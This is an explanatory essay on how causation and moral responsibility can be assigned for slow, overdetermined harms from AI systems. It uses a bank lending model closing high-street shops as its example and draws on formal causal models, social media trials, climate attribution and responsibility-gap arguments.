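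Chockler and Halpern define an action's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect it to have, given what that person believes beforehand. In a firing squad of ten, one marksman has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose a loan officer decides the bakery's application first and thinks the number of other refusals is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If there are four or fewer, the street survives, and the bakery's refusal has a degree of responsibility of 0. If there are five, six, seven, eight or nine, the degrees are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, respectively. The average over all ten possibilities is about 0.23, which is the officer's degree of blame for the street's failure.

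Blame in this sense depends on what the person believes, even if the belief is wrong. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of a marksman who is mistakenly certain that he has the live bullet. His degree of blame is 1, although he did not cause the death. An officer who had never thought about the street would have a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest that it may be better to use what someone should have believed, as courts sometimes do. They also say that their measures leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, both of which matter to moral responsibility.

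### The refusal or the rule

The high street case is much easier to judge if the question is whether the decision rule caused the harm. All ten refusals came from one model with one cut-off score. If the bank had set a cut-off that approved at least five of the shops, no more than five would have closed, and the street would have survived. The rule therefore passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1. The answer depends on whether one judges a single refusal or the rule.

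Judging the rule makes sense here because one organisation chose it and could have chosen another. But if ten unconnected banks had each refused the same shop using their own methods, there would be no common rule to judge, and the harm would still be overdetermined. RealPage is a mixed case because its software is a single rule that could pass the but-for test even if no single landlord's use of it did.

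Judging the rule also requires choosing an alternative to compare it with. Suppose that without the model, the bank's loan officers would have refused seven of the ten shops. The street would have failed anyway, so the model made no difference compared with the officers, but it did make a difference compared with a more generous cut-off. A bank defending itself will prefer the first comparison, and the shopkeepers will prefer the second.

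The formal definitions do not settle this dispute. In Halpern and Pearl's approach, a decision counts as a cause if some alternative in the model would have prevented the outcome, so the result depends on which alternatives the person building the model included. A very generous cut-off might have saved the street but bankrupted the bank. Whether to include it depends partly on what the bank could reasonably have done, which is a moral and commercial question as well as a causal one.

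### When someone else acts in between

The but-for test can also count too many things as causes. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child who is born as a result grows up and murders someone. The victim would be alive but for the doctor's mistake, yet it would be absurd to hold the doctor responsible for the murder.

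In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré divided the factors necessary for a harm into causes and mere conditions. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that they argued courts take this distinction from ordinary causal judgements. In their account, people tend to pick out as causes whatever was abnormal in the circumstances, and above all free and deliberate human acts. If such an act comes between an earlier event and the harm, people usually treat the earlier event as a mere condition.

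According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the law in English-speaking countries sets strict conditions for an intervening act to break the chain of causation. The intervening person must act after the defendant and make a significant difference to the harm. The act must be voluntary, and its motive must not come from the defendant. Someone who acts under threat, out of necessity or because of a legal duty does not break the chain, and neither does a young child. The person must also be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm, and carelessness alone is not enough.

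By these conditions, the customers who drove to the next town did not break the chain between the refusals and the street's failure, because they meant no harm, but someone who burned down half the shops would have. The Dutch officials who demanded full repayment of childcare benefits were applying the law as the tax authority and the courts then read it, so their decisions would not break the chain between the risk model and the harm to families. The social media user who attacks a refugee is a harder case. He acts freely and intends the harm, but if the posts that the platform chose for him gave him his motive, his act was not independent of the ranking.

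Legal theorists disagree about whether an intervening act affects causation. Some, including Leon Green, Richard Wright and Jane Stapleton, hold that the only causal question is whether the earlier event contributed to the harm, and that the rest of the inquiry is about who should be held responsible. If they are right, a study showing that a change in ranking added three attacks has established causation, and the attackers' free choices bear only on responsibility. This view is more useful for research on AI systems because it lets investigators measure an effect before anyone agrees about blame. Hart and Honoré may still be right about how people ordinarily speak.

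### Why proving every link may not be enough

To find out whether a decision caused a distant harm, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the decision. Proving each link in the chain between them can give the wrong answer, even if every link is sound. Suppose a bank refuses a bakery a loan, the baker therefore applies for a council grant, and the grant keeps the bakery open. The refusal caused the application, and the application caused the bakery's survival. But the refusal did not cause the bakery's survival, because the loan would have kept it open too.

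Where causation does carry along a chain, the effect often shrinks. Suppose a refusal raises the chance that a shop closes by 40 percentage points. The closure raises the chance that the café opposite closes by 10 points, and the café's closure raises the chance that the town loses a bus route by 5 points. If the refusal affects the bus route only in this way, it raises the chance of losing the route by

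0.40 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

The law has a similar idea. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes causal contribution as "petering out" when a harm is remote in time and space. That seems reasonable for one refusal. But if a lender used the same lending rule to refuse 5,000 such shops around the country, and the effects added up, towns would be expected to lose ten bus routes in total.

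### Contributions too small to notice

Each refusal on the high street closed a shop, but other contributions to a harm seem to do no damage by themselves. A platform might show each user one more hostile post a day without making anyone noticeably angrier that day.

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the example of the harmless torturers. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each wired to a machine. At first, each torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but each torturer can truthfully claim that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

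Parfit thought the torturers obviously still act wrongly. He argued that effects too small to perceive can matter morally, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To identify the set, he looked for the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the high street example, any five refusals form such a set, and Halpern's modified definition gives the same result. Neither approach picks out a particular five, so each of ten separate lenders could claim to be outside the guilty group.

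Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that an act which will probably make no difference can still be wrong because of its expected effect. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds. A customer who does not know how many the butcher has sold should therefore expect to cause the production of one chicken on average.

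The same calculation works for the high street if the number of other refusals is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The bakery's refusal is decisive only if exactly five other shops are refused, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of making the street fail. If the failure would cost the town £1 million, the refusal has an expected cost of £100,000. This equals the refusal's share of the harm if blame is divided equally among all ten refusals.

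Mark Budolfson disputes the general argument in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019). He argues that the average effect of many acts can be a very bad guide to the expected effect of one more act. Slack in real supply chains, such as spare stock and waste, absorbs small changes in demand, so one shopper's chance of affecting production may be far lower than Kagan's example suggests.

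In the high street example, the chance that the bank refuses exactly five of the other nine applications varies widely with how it decides them. If it tossed a coin for each, the chance would be about 25%. If it refused each independently with a probability of 90%, the chance would be about 0.7%, and the expected cost of the bakery's refusal would fall from £100,000 to about £7,400. If one rule always refused all ten shops, the chance would be zero.

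That last possibility is a serious problem for applying Kagan's argument to individual AI decisions. The argument depends on people being uncertain about what others will do, and that uncertainty disappears when one model treats similar applicants alike. An employee who knows how the model works could correctly conclude that approving the bakery's loan would not save the street. The expected-effect argument still counts against choosing the rule. Chockler and Halpern's measure, however, still assigns each individual refusal a degree of responsibility of 1/5.

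Kagan's argument also has to cover the case of the torturers, where no single turn of the switch seems to make a difference. He replied that there must be some turn after which a victim who is asked about the pain gives a different answer, so at least one turn matters. Julia Nefsky objected in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that the victim could give a different answer without feeling any different. The boundary between mild and severe pain may be vague, with no exact turn at which one becomes the other.

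In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky proposed that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome does not depend on it. Roughly, the act is worthwhile if the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. On this view, a loan to the bakery could help save the street while the bank's other decisions are open, even if the loan turns out not to be decisive. It is harder to see how the loan could help once, under a fixed rule, the other nine shops are certain to get nothing. At that point, the person who can help is whoever can change the rule.

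### What a program can work out

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents TrAC, a program that takes a complete causal model and finds every cause of an outcome under Halpern's modified definition. Earlier exact methods returned only one smallest cause, which is not enough to calculate degrees of responsibility or some formal measures of harm.

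TrAC starts with the outcome that did not happen, such as the street surviving, and works backwards through the equations to find the combinations of values that would have produced it. It then checks which groups of variables would have had to change while others kept their actual values, and discards any group that contains a smaller sufficient group. Woydt and colleagues prove that this procedure finds all the causes and no false ones.

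They illustrate the program with a forest fire. If lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned the forest down, the two together are the only cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the fire needed both, each is a separate cause with a degree of 1. For the high street, the program should return the 252 groups of five refusals as causes. The formula that Woydt and colleagues use for the modified definition divides 1 by the total number of variables in the cause and variables held fixed, which again gives each refusal a degree of 1/5.

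The tests used 390 randomly generated models with 3 to 15 variables. The program completed all of them on a computer with 32 GB of memory, taking up to about 27 minutes, but ran out of memory with 16 variables. The simple model of the high street has 11 variables, one for each of the ten refusals and one for the street's failure. Adding a variable for each shop's closure would bring the total to 21 and raise the number of causes from 252 to 8,064, even though nothing about the street would have changed. The number rises because a refusal and the closure it leads to can replace each other in a group.

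The program also requires a model with no feedback loops and with every equation known. Runaway policing and lending models that are retrained on their own results do not meet these requirements directly. A researcher could remove the loop by using separate variables for each year, but recording whether ten shops were open in each of four years already takes 40 variables.

Even a much faster program would only work out the consequences of the model someone gave it. If an economist concludes that the street needed eight closures to fail, not six, each refusal's degree of responsibility rises from 1/5 to 1/3. If the street needed all ten, every refusal becomes a but-for cause. Nobody knows this threshold for a real street, and a street may not have an exact one.

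The choice of variables can matter as much as the equations. Halpern gives the example of an engineer who switches a train from the left-hand track to the right-hand one, although the tracks meet again further on. If one variable records which track the train took, switching the train is not a cause of its arrival. If the model has one variable for whether the train was on the left track and another for whether it was on the right, switching the train is a cause, because the definition then allows "not on the left track" to be held fixed. A bank and its critics could model the same refusals with variables that differ in this way, and both could apply the definition correctly.

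Halpern concluded in 2008 that a model needs information about what is normal as well as equations. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The equations have the same form as those for the forest fire that lightning or a match could have started alone, but people call the lightning a cause of the fire and do not call the antidote a cause of the drinker's survival. They ignore the possibility of poisoning because it would have been abnormal. In the high street example, someone would have to decide whether it was normal for a bank to lend to such shops, and a bank that has refused them for years may disagree with the shopkeepers.

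## How researchers test for the link, and why it is hard to measure

To apply Halpern's definition to a real high street, researchers must first estimate what would have happened if the bank had made the loans. They can often estimate what would have happened without an AI system by comparing people it affected with similar people it did not. They have no similar comparison for a whole society. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that nobody can observe one society both with and without social media. Nearly 5 billion people use it, so researchers can hardly find non-users who resemble users.

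### One person quitting

In a typical randomised trial of social media, researchers ask some users to give it up for a few weeks while almost everyone they know keeps using it. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that these trials test a local change, whereas critics blame a global one, the mass adoption of social media by teenagers. Suppose 90% of the pupils at a school use an app, and 14% of them are depressed. If one user quit, her risk would drop to 13%, but if the app had never reached the school, her risk would be 8%. A trial of quitting would find an effect of 1 percentage point, although the app raised users' risk by 6 points.

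The trial misses the other 5 points because of interference between people, which also limits the feed experiments. Felton describes several ways this interference could happen. Users show posts to friends who have no account, and low mood can spread from one teenager to another. Someone who quits may miss out on a social life that has moved online. Institutions also adapt to widespread use. Felton concludes only that small effects in such trials are weak evidence against a large global effect, not that the global effect is large.

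The effect on other people can be larger than the effect on the person exposed. In a nationwide US experiment, Facebook showed users a message that let them share that they had voted and told them how many others had. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this led to about 60,000 extra votes among the users who saw the message and another 280,000 among their friends. A comparison limited to the users who saw it would have found less than a fifth of these votes.

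Interference can also make a system look more powerful than it is. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and a researcher gives half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. Those with the tool get 12 of the jobs and those without it get 8, so the tool seems to raise the chance of getting a job from 16% to 24%. But the average chance would be 20% whether everyone or no one had the tool, because there would still be only 20 jobs.

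One remedy is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers assign whole schools or towns instead of individuals. Influence between pupils at the same school then counts as part of the effect. Felton thinks such trials could also help researchers study widespread access to generative AI. The trials still don't capture changes in national politics or culture, because those changes reach every school, including those used for comparison.

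### Weeks of quitting after years of use

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short trials of quitting to an experiment in which long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, stop for a week. The users would speak the language almost as well as before, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them little. This is an example of hysteresis, in which removing a cause does not simply reverse its effect. The experiment on X's algorithm fits this pattern, because switching it on changed people's opinions but switching it off did not.

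A short trial can get the direction of an effect wrong. Smokers who quit tend to become irritable and gain weight in the first two weeks, so a study that ended then would make smoking look beneficial.

Felton adds that a trial of joining social media needs people who have never used it, while a trial of quitting needs current users. A teenager might start comparing herself with others within three weeks of joining and still be doing so three weeks after quitting.

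Natural experiments sometimes let researchers study the change they care about over a longer period. Economists have used Facebook's gradual spread across US college campuses to study its effect on mental health. Whole campuses gained access together, so the comparison includes some of the influence students have on each other. But Facebook did not choose the campuses at random, and the Facebook of the mid-2000s was a very different product from today's. Any study long enough to observe slow harm has this second problem, because companies change their systems while researchers wait for results.

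### Heavy users and average users

People choose how much to use a system, and that choice may depend on the outcome that researchers want to explain. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues assigned participants to different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different types of conversation. The trial found no significant effect of either on the outcomes it measured, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers had not assigned anyone to heavier use, so this pattern may reflect reverse causation, in which people who were already struggling turned to the chatbot more often.

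To test whether a chatbot causes harm, researchers have to vary something themselves. Li and colleagues recommend changing one feature, such as how the assistant responds or what it remembers, while keeping the rest similar. That would show whether the feature does harm, which is more useful to a developer than knowing whether chatbots do harm in general.

Effects may also differ between people. In one study of adolescents that Li and colleagues cite, some felt better when they used social media more, some felt worse, and for others there was little or no connection. The average could be close to zero. Looking at subgroups helps, but it makes false positives more likely. If a system has no effect on anyone and researchers test 20 separate subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. They should therefore choose the subgroups before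 they see the results.

### What only the company can measure

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes large social media platforms as "walled gardens". Outsiders have little access to them and often do not know which experiments the platforms are running. Many researchers therefore rely on laboratory surveys, simplified copies of a platform, or simulated users. These methods let researchers control what people see, but they leave out the years of habits and friendships through which a distant harm would develop.

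Companies have much better tools than outside researchers. According to *Causal inference with dyadic data in randomized experiments* (2025), major platforms run dozens of experiments a day. The paper's method can use counts of the messages each user exchanges with each contact, which help show how one user's treatment affects another. Outside researchers rarely have such records.

*Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026), a study conducted with a major social network, measured how new sharing features spread activity from user to user. Effects on engagement often grew as more users received a feature. The platform used the results of one test to decide to launch a feature to everyone. In principle, a company could use similar methods to study the spread of harassment or hostile posts, so interference between users does not by itself mean that these harms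 can't be measured.

### Small effects on very many people

Suppose 1.0% of people would have some bad outcome without an AI system, and 1.1% have it with the system. The number of people a study needs in each group to detect the difference is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P0(1 − P0) + P1(1 − P1)] ÷ (P1 − P0)²

P0 is the risk without the system and P1 is the risk with it. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% threshold, and the 0.84 comes from a statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The formula gives a required sample size of about 163,000 people in each group. Among a billion users, the same rise in risk would mean a million more people with the bad outcome.

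A study with 5,000 people in each group would, on average, find 50 cases in one and 55 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. It would detect the effect only about 8% of the time. If it found exactly the true difference of 0.1 percentage points, its 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.5. That result would be compatible with harm to five million people out of a billion, though a newspaper might report that the study found no effect.

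Because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between groups, a study needs nearly four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Rare outcomes require even larger samples. Detecting a 10% rise in an outcome that affects one person in 10,000 takes about 16.5 million people in each group.

Assigning whole towns to reduce interference makes the study larger still, because people in the same town tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra resident adds less information. If researchers follow 1,000 people in each town, even a correlation of 0.001 between residents' outcomes doubles the required number of people, and the study needs about 326 towns in each group.

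A company with a billion users has enough people to detect a very small difference, but a large sample does not make a comparison fair. If heavy users were already less healthy than light users, the company would only measure that existing difference more precisely by including all billion users.

### What a rate among users leaves out

Once researchers have a fair comparison, they can calculate the attributable fraction, which is the share of the risk among exposed people that would be absent without the exposure:

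attributable fraction = 1 − P0/P1

In the example above, this fraction is 1 − 1.0/1.1, or about 9%. Of a billion users, 11 million would have the bad outcome. One million of them would not have had it without the system, but the calculation does not show which ones. If the system more than doubled the risk, the fraction would be above one half, a threshold that matters in some court cases.

The fraction reflects only the net change. If the system caused 3 million cases and prevented 2 million others, the total would still rise from 10 million to 11 million and the fraction would be 9%, even though the system had caused 27% of the cases.

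Calculating the fraction requires both P0 and P1, and companies often publish figures that correspond only to P1. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that this was about 560,000 people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. This estimate covers people who showed possible signs of illness from any cause, and some of them would have been ill if ChatGPT had never existed, so it should not be read as the number of people whom ChatGPT made ill.

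The figure is uncertain even as a count. OpenAI warned that it might change substantially, and that detecting a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. When a condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make up much of the total. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of users, those users would be 40 of every 70 people it flagged.

To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how often the same people would have shown such signs without it. If that rate was 0.06%, ChatGPT would account for about 80,000 of the 560,000 people, an attributable fraction of 14%. If it was 0.08%, ChatGPT would have prevented more cases than it caused.

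Comparing users with non-users would not answer this, because a person who is becoming manic may start writing to a chatbot all night, and non-users leave no conversations to check for signs. A better study would give an updated model to a random half of consenting users a few months early, then compare psychiatric diagnoses in the two halves. Detecting a difference between rates of 0.06% and 0.07% would take about a million people in each group. No university could easily recruit that many people, but they would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The study would show only the effect of the update, not of ChatGPT as a whole.

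OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65%. This figure measures what the model wrote and does not show what happened to the people who read it.

### How climate scientists trace a heatwave to a company

Climate scientists also have no second Earth to compare ours with, but they have gone much further in estimating what one would look like. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) linked 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 to the emissions of 180 "carbon majors", companies and states that produce fossil fuels or cement.

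For each heatwave, the researchers calculated the average temperature in the affected region during the event. They then used weather data and climate models to estimate how the chance of such heat depends on the global average temperature. This gave them the chance of the heatwave in the climate in which it happened (P1) and in the climate of 1850–1900 (P0). The probability ratio is P1 divided by P0.

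The lowest ratio, for a heatwave in India in May 2006, was 1.22, which corresponds to an attributable fraction of 18%. The median ratio was about 20 for heatwaves in 2000–2009, a fraction of 95%, and about 200 for heatwaves in 2010–2019.

To find one producer's contribution, the researchers estimated its emissions from production records, then used a climate model to compare the actual world with one in which that producer had emitted nothing. Together, the 180 producers accounted for 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense* reports that emissions linked to Saudi Aramco made the heatwaves 0.04°C hotter on average and 51 of them at least 10,000 times more likely.

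Such a small amount of warming can have such a large effect because the effect is measured against the chance of the heatwave before industrial warming, which in some cases was almost zero. Suppose the yearly chance of a heatwave rose from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and one producer accounted for 1% of that increase. Adding that producer's contribution to the original climate would make the heatwave about 10,000 times more likely. Subtracting it from today's climate would make the heatwave only about 1% less likely. Anyone using such figures to judge a company needs to know which comparison produced them.

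The estimates are also imprecise. According to Scientific American, uncertainty is often high for individual producers, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are rare. For the 2021 heatwave in the US Pacific Northwest, the central estimate was that climate change had made it more than 10,000 times more likely, but the lower bound was 7 times. Even the lower bound gives an attributable fraction of 86%, so the conclusion that the heatwave was unlikely without climate change does not depend on the exact number.

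### Why AI research cannot yet do the same

In climate science, this method depends on a tested model and a long baseline, and AI research has neither. Climate models are built on physics, and scientists can check them against more than a century of temperature records. Nobody has a comparable model of how a change in a ranking algorithm affects a country's politics. Economists do have models of competition, but their estimates of how much pricing software raised rents differ widely.

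Researchers also have difficulty separating the effects of changes that happen close together, because they have only a few years of data before and after each one. People began using ChatGPT in late 2022, soon after a pandemic had disrupted work, school and mental health. Social media spread at about the same time as smartphones.

Researchers cannot divide up political anger among platforms by counting the posts each one showed, because the effect of a post depends on who reads it and what else they have read. Counting works for global warming because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whichever company's fuel it came from.

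In climate attribution, Quilcaille and colleagues explain how emissions affected temperatures, but say that extending the method to effects on society remains a challenge. The number of deaths in a heatwave, for example, depends on the temperature, but also on how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are. AI attribution would face this kind of problem from the start, because most distant harms from AI involve people's behaviour.

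Bak-Coleman and colleagues still see climate science and epidemiology as good examples to follow, because both fields combine experiments, observation and simulation instead of relying on one decisive trial. Felton reaches a similar conclusion. Epidemiologists in the 1950s had no randomised trial of smoking, but several kinds of imperfect evidence all pointed to it as a cause of lung cancer. Combining evidence works only if the studies have different weaknesses, and ten trials in which individuals quit social media for a month would all miss the same interference.

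### What incident records can show

Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents from three of these databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They then focused on 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to see whether those companies had warned investors about that kind of harm.

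They also classified where each harm arose. Apart from seven incidents involving warnings that companies later dropped, 1,107 incidents arose from what a system could or could not do, 472 from how people interacted with it, and 315, or about 17%, from its systemic effects on society. They separately classified incidents by type of harm and put 169 under "social system harms", which include damage to the news, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. In one of these, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

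The 17% does not measure how much of the harm from AI is systemic. The databases rely on media coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. The sample also excludes companies that do not file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Selecting companies this way changed the mix of harms considerably, with malicious use making up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample. Language models assigned the labels, and two models agreed less often about where a harm arose than about what type it was.

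Incident records are limited as evidence of causation because they do not count how often people used AI without harm, so researchers cannot use them to calculate a rate of harm. Incidents also enter a database because somebody has already connected them with AI, and some entries are only allegations. The records can show that a kind of harm is worth investigating, but investigators then need a comparison from another source.

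Companies' own reports are unlikely to provide the evidence researchers need. Allmendinger and colleagues found that SEC filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but 2% of social system harms. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The researchers suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money, and that harm spread across society seldom gives any one person a claim against the company responsible.

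### Why slow harm escapes notice

Li and colleagues give three reasons why people miss accumulative harm. It is hard to see because a user's gradual loss of interest in other points of view, unlike a dangerous answer, leaves no record that a reviewer can copy and inspect. It is hard to attribute because users bring their own beliefs, needs and relationships to each conversation. And it is hard to measure because researchers have to decide which outcome matters, how long to follow people, and what to compare them with.

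Researchers have mostly measured AI models and their output. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles, taken from 257 papers. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model and 42.6% assessed its output, with some counted under both. Only 25.4% assessed how users interacted with the output. Many of the measures had little connection to where people experience harm, so a developer could do well on most of them without learning whether its product had harmed anyone.

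Li and colleagues caution that difficulty in detecting a harm is not evidence that the harm is absent, though it is not evidence that the harm exists either. They cite research in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion, so months of use could help some users. To settle the question, researchers would have to define the harm in advance and follow people long enough to see it. Li and colleagues accept that this is expensive and would not require it for every product. A tool for one isolated task needs less study than an assistant that gives someone personal advice for years, and tests of single replies cannot show that years of such advice are safe.

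## Who is responsible for harm that nobody intended

Proof that the bank's lending rule made the high street fail would establish causation, but most philosophers also require knowledge and control before they hold a person morally responsible. Nobody at the bank wanted the street to fail, so the dispute is about what people there knew or should have known, and what they could have done differently.

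Distance weakens all three conditions. The bank's contribution mixes with those of landlords, customers and other lenders. The analysts who trained the model knew a lot about defaults but little about how shops on one street depend on each other, and some had probably changed jobs before the first shop closed. Knowledge and control may also belong to different people, so that the bank as a whole has both but no single employee does. Branch staff might watch the shops close without any power over the cut-off score, while the executive who could change the score sees only that fewer loans are going bad.

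### A formal version of the conditions

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Beckers turns these conditions into a definition that an AI system could apply to its own decisions. He assumes, without arguing for it, that a system controls any action that results from its program running correctly. The agent, human or machine, is then responsible for an outcome if two further conditions hold.

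- The action caused the outcome, according to a refined version of the NESS test.
- The agent believed that some other action would have made the outcome less likely. Failing that, the agent believed that some other action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be a cause of it.

The loan officer who decides the bakery's application first thinks the number of other refusals is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The street fails if six shops close. If the officer refuses the loan, the chance of failure is 50%, because five other refusals are then enough. If the officer approves it, the chance is 40%. Refusing makes failure more likely, so an officer who refuses is responsible if the street fails.

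Suppose the officer knows that the bank has already refused the other nine shops, so the street will fail whatever happens to the bakery. But refusing the loan would make the officer's decision one of the causes of that failure, and approving it would not, so the officer is still responsible. Beckers defends this result with the example of a firing squad of ten trained marksmen, each certain that the others will shoot. Under a definition based only on the chance of the victim's death, none of them would be responsible, which he finds unacceptable.

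He gives priority to the chance of the outcome because people can sometimes make themselves less likely to be a cause of harm by making the harm more likely. In his example, an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will turn on a switch that sets off a bomb. If the assassin turns on his own switch, the explosion becomes certain, but because of the wiring, the assassin's chance of being a cause of it falls from 60% to 40%. He is still plainly responsible for the explosion.

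Like Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame, the definition depends on the agent's own beliefs, so an officer who has never thought about the street is not responsible under it. A bank could therefore protect its staff by making sure that nobody asked about effects on the street. Judging officers by what they should have believed would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide what a reasonable loan officer would have foreseen. Beckers also sets aside responsibility that comes with a role, such as a captain's responsibility for whatever happens on the ship. A bank's chief executive may have this kind of responsibility even without knowing about the lending model.

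### Whether learning systems leave a gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm that nobody is responsible for. With an ordinary machine, people can blame the manufacturer for a defect or the operator for misuse, because each can predict what the machine will do. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it operates, in ways neither can predict. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for behaviour they could not control, so society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

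Suppose the bank's model keeps learning from new repayment records after the bank installs it. In tests, it had treated small shops normally. Over the next two years, it learns to give a lower rating to any shop near one that has closed, so each closure makes the next more likely. No engineer wrote that rule, and nobody at the bank knows it exists.

Responsibility normally requires less foresight than Matthias's argument demands. The owner of a bad-tempered dog cannot predict whom it will bite or when, but is still responsible for letting it off the lead. The bank chose a model that would keep changing, and it could have reviewed the model's refusals every few months. Since 2004, researchers have described feedback loops in lending and policing in detail, so a bank can hardly call this kind of failure unimaginable. Matthias's argument is most convincing when a harm is the first of its kind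 and careful testing and monitoring would have missed it.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, people may be unable to explain what a system did, officials may be unable to answer to the public for it, and those who run it may not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm. The bank could deal with much of this by keeping records and putting a named person in charge of each model, whether or not anyone deserves blame for what happened to the street.

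### Intention at every stage

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that no existing machine-learning system is ever cut off from human intention. Every system needs an objective before it can learn, and a person has to choose that objective. People make further choices at each later stage, which Hilbert divides into layers:

| Layer | What people choose | In the lending case |
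|---|---|---|
| 0 | The objective | Predict who will repay |
| 1 | Training data, model design and corrections | Use the bank's past loans |
| 2 | Where and how to use the system | Apply one cut-off score to all small shops |
| 3 | Instructions at the time of use | Enter each shop's application |
| 4 | Monitoring and correction afterwards | Check, or don't check, what happens to refused shops |

Hilbert grades responsibility at each layer by how specifically people intended the result and how well they could have foreseen it. The maker of a die with only one possible result knows what it will show. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. If five identical numbers in a row would injure someone, this maker cannot know when that will happen but can calculate that it will happen about once in every 1,300 sets of five rolls, and so should warn users or change the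 design. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides and holds its developer responsible for the odds.

This is a good answer to the claim that a system's unpredictability excuses its makers. It does not show that intending an objective is enough to make someone responsible for unforeseeable harm, and Hilbert does not claim that it does. His test for liability is whether deliberate decisions made this category of harm a foreseeable risk. If the category was not foreseeable, the five layers identify the people whose choices led to the harm but don't show that any of them did wrong. A chain of deliberate choices also connects the architect of the bank's head office to every loan refused there, but the architect is not to blame for the refusals. The responsibility gap Matthias described is therefore smaller than he thought, but it remains for kinds of harm that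 nobody could have foreseen.

Hilbert also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they choose to reach their ends. On this view, the bank intended the refusals, which were its means of reducing bad loans, but not the street's failure, which did nothing to reduce them and may have lost the bank customers. A social media company can be in a worse position if its managers know that angry posts keep people reading and promote them for that reason, because they then intend to make readers angry as a means to their end.

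The last layer of the account is the most useful for slow harm. The street took four years to fail. Even if nobody could have foreseen that when the bank installed the model, somebody could have noticed after the third closure. A long delay makes causation harder to prove, but it also gives people more chances to notice the harm and stop it. However, shops that are refused drop out of the bank's records, so a duty to respond to harm would achieve little here without a duty to look for it.

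Hilbert has given expert testimony in litigation over social media and AI, and he thanks a lawyer whose firm represents people suing such companies. These ties are a reason for caution about his claim that liability is largely settled, but they don't affect the logic of the argument.

### Responsibility without fault

Some philosophers think it is wrong to look for a person at fault when many harmless acts combine to do harm. In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi proposed that everyone in a network who causally contributed to such an outcome should be held fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, until they show why they should be excused. He based part of the idea on how neural networks learn, where an error in the output leads to adjustments throughout the network. People who know in advance that they will be held responsible have a reason to be careful.

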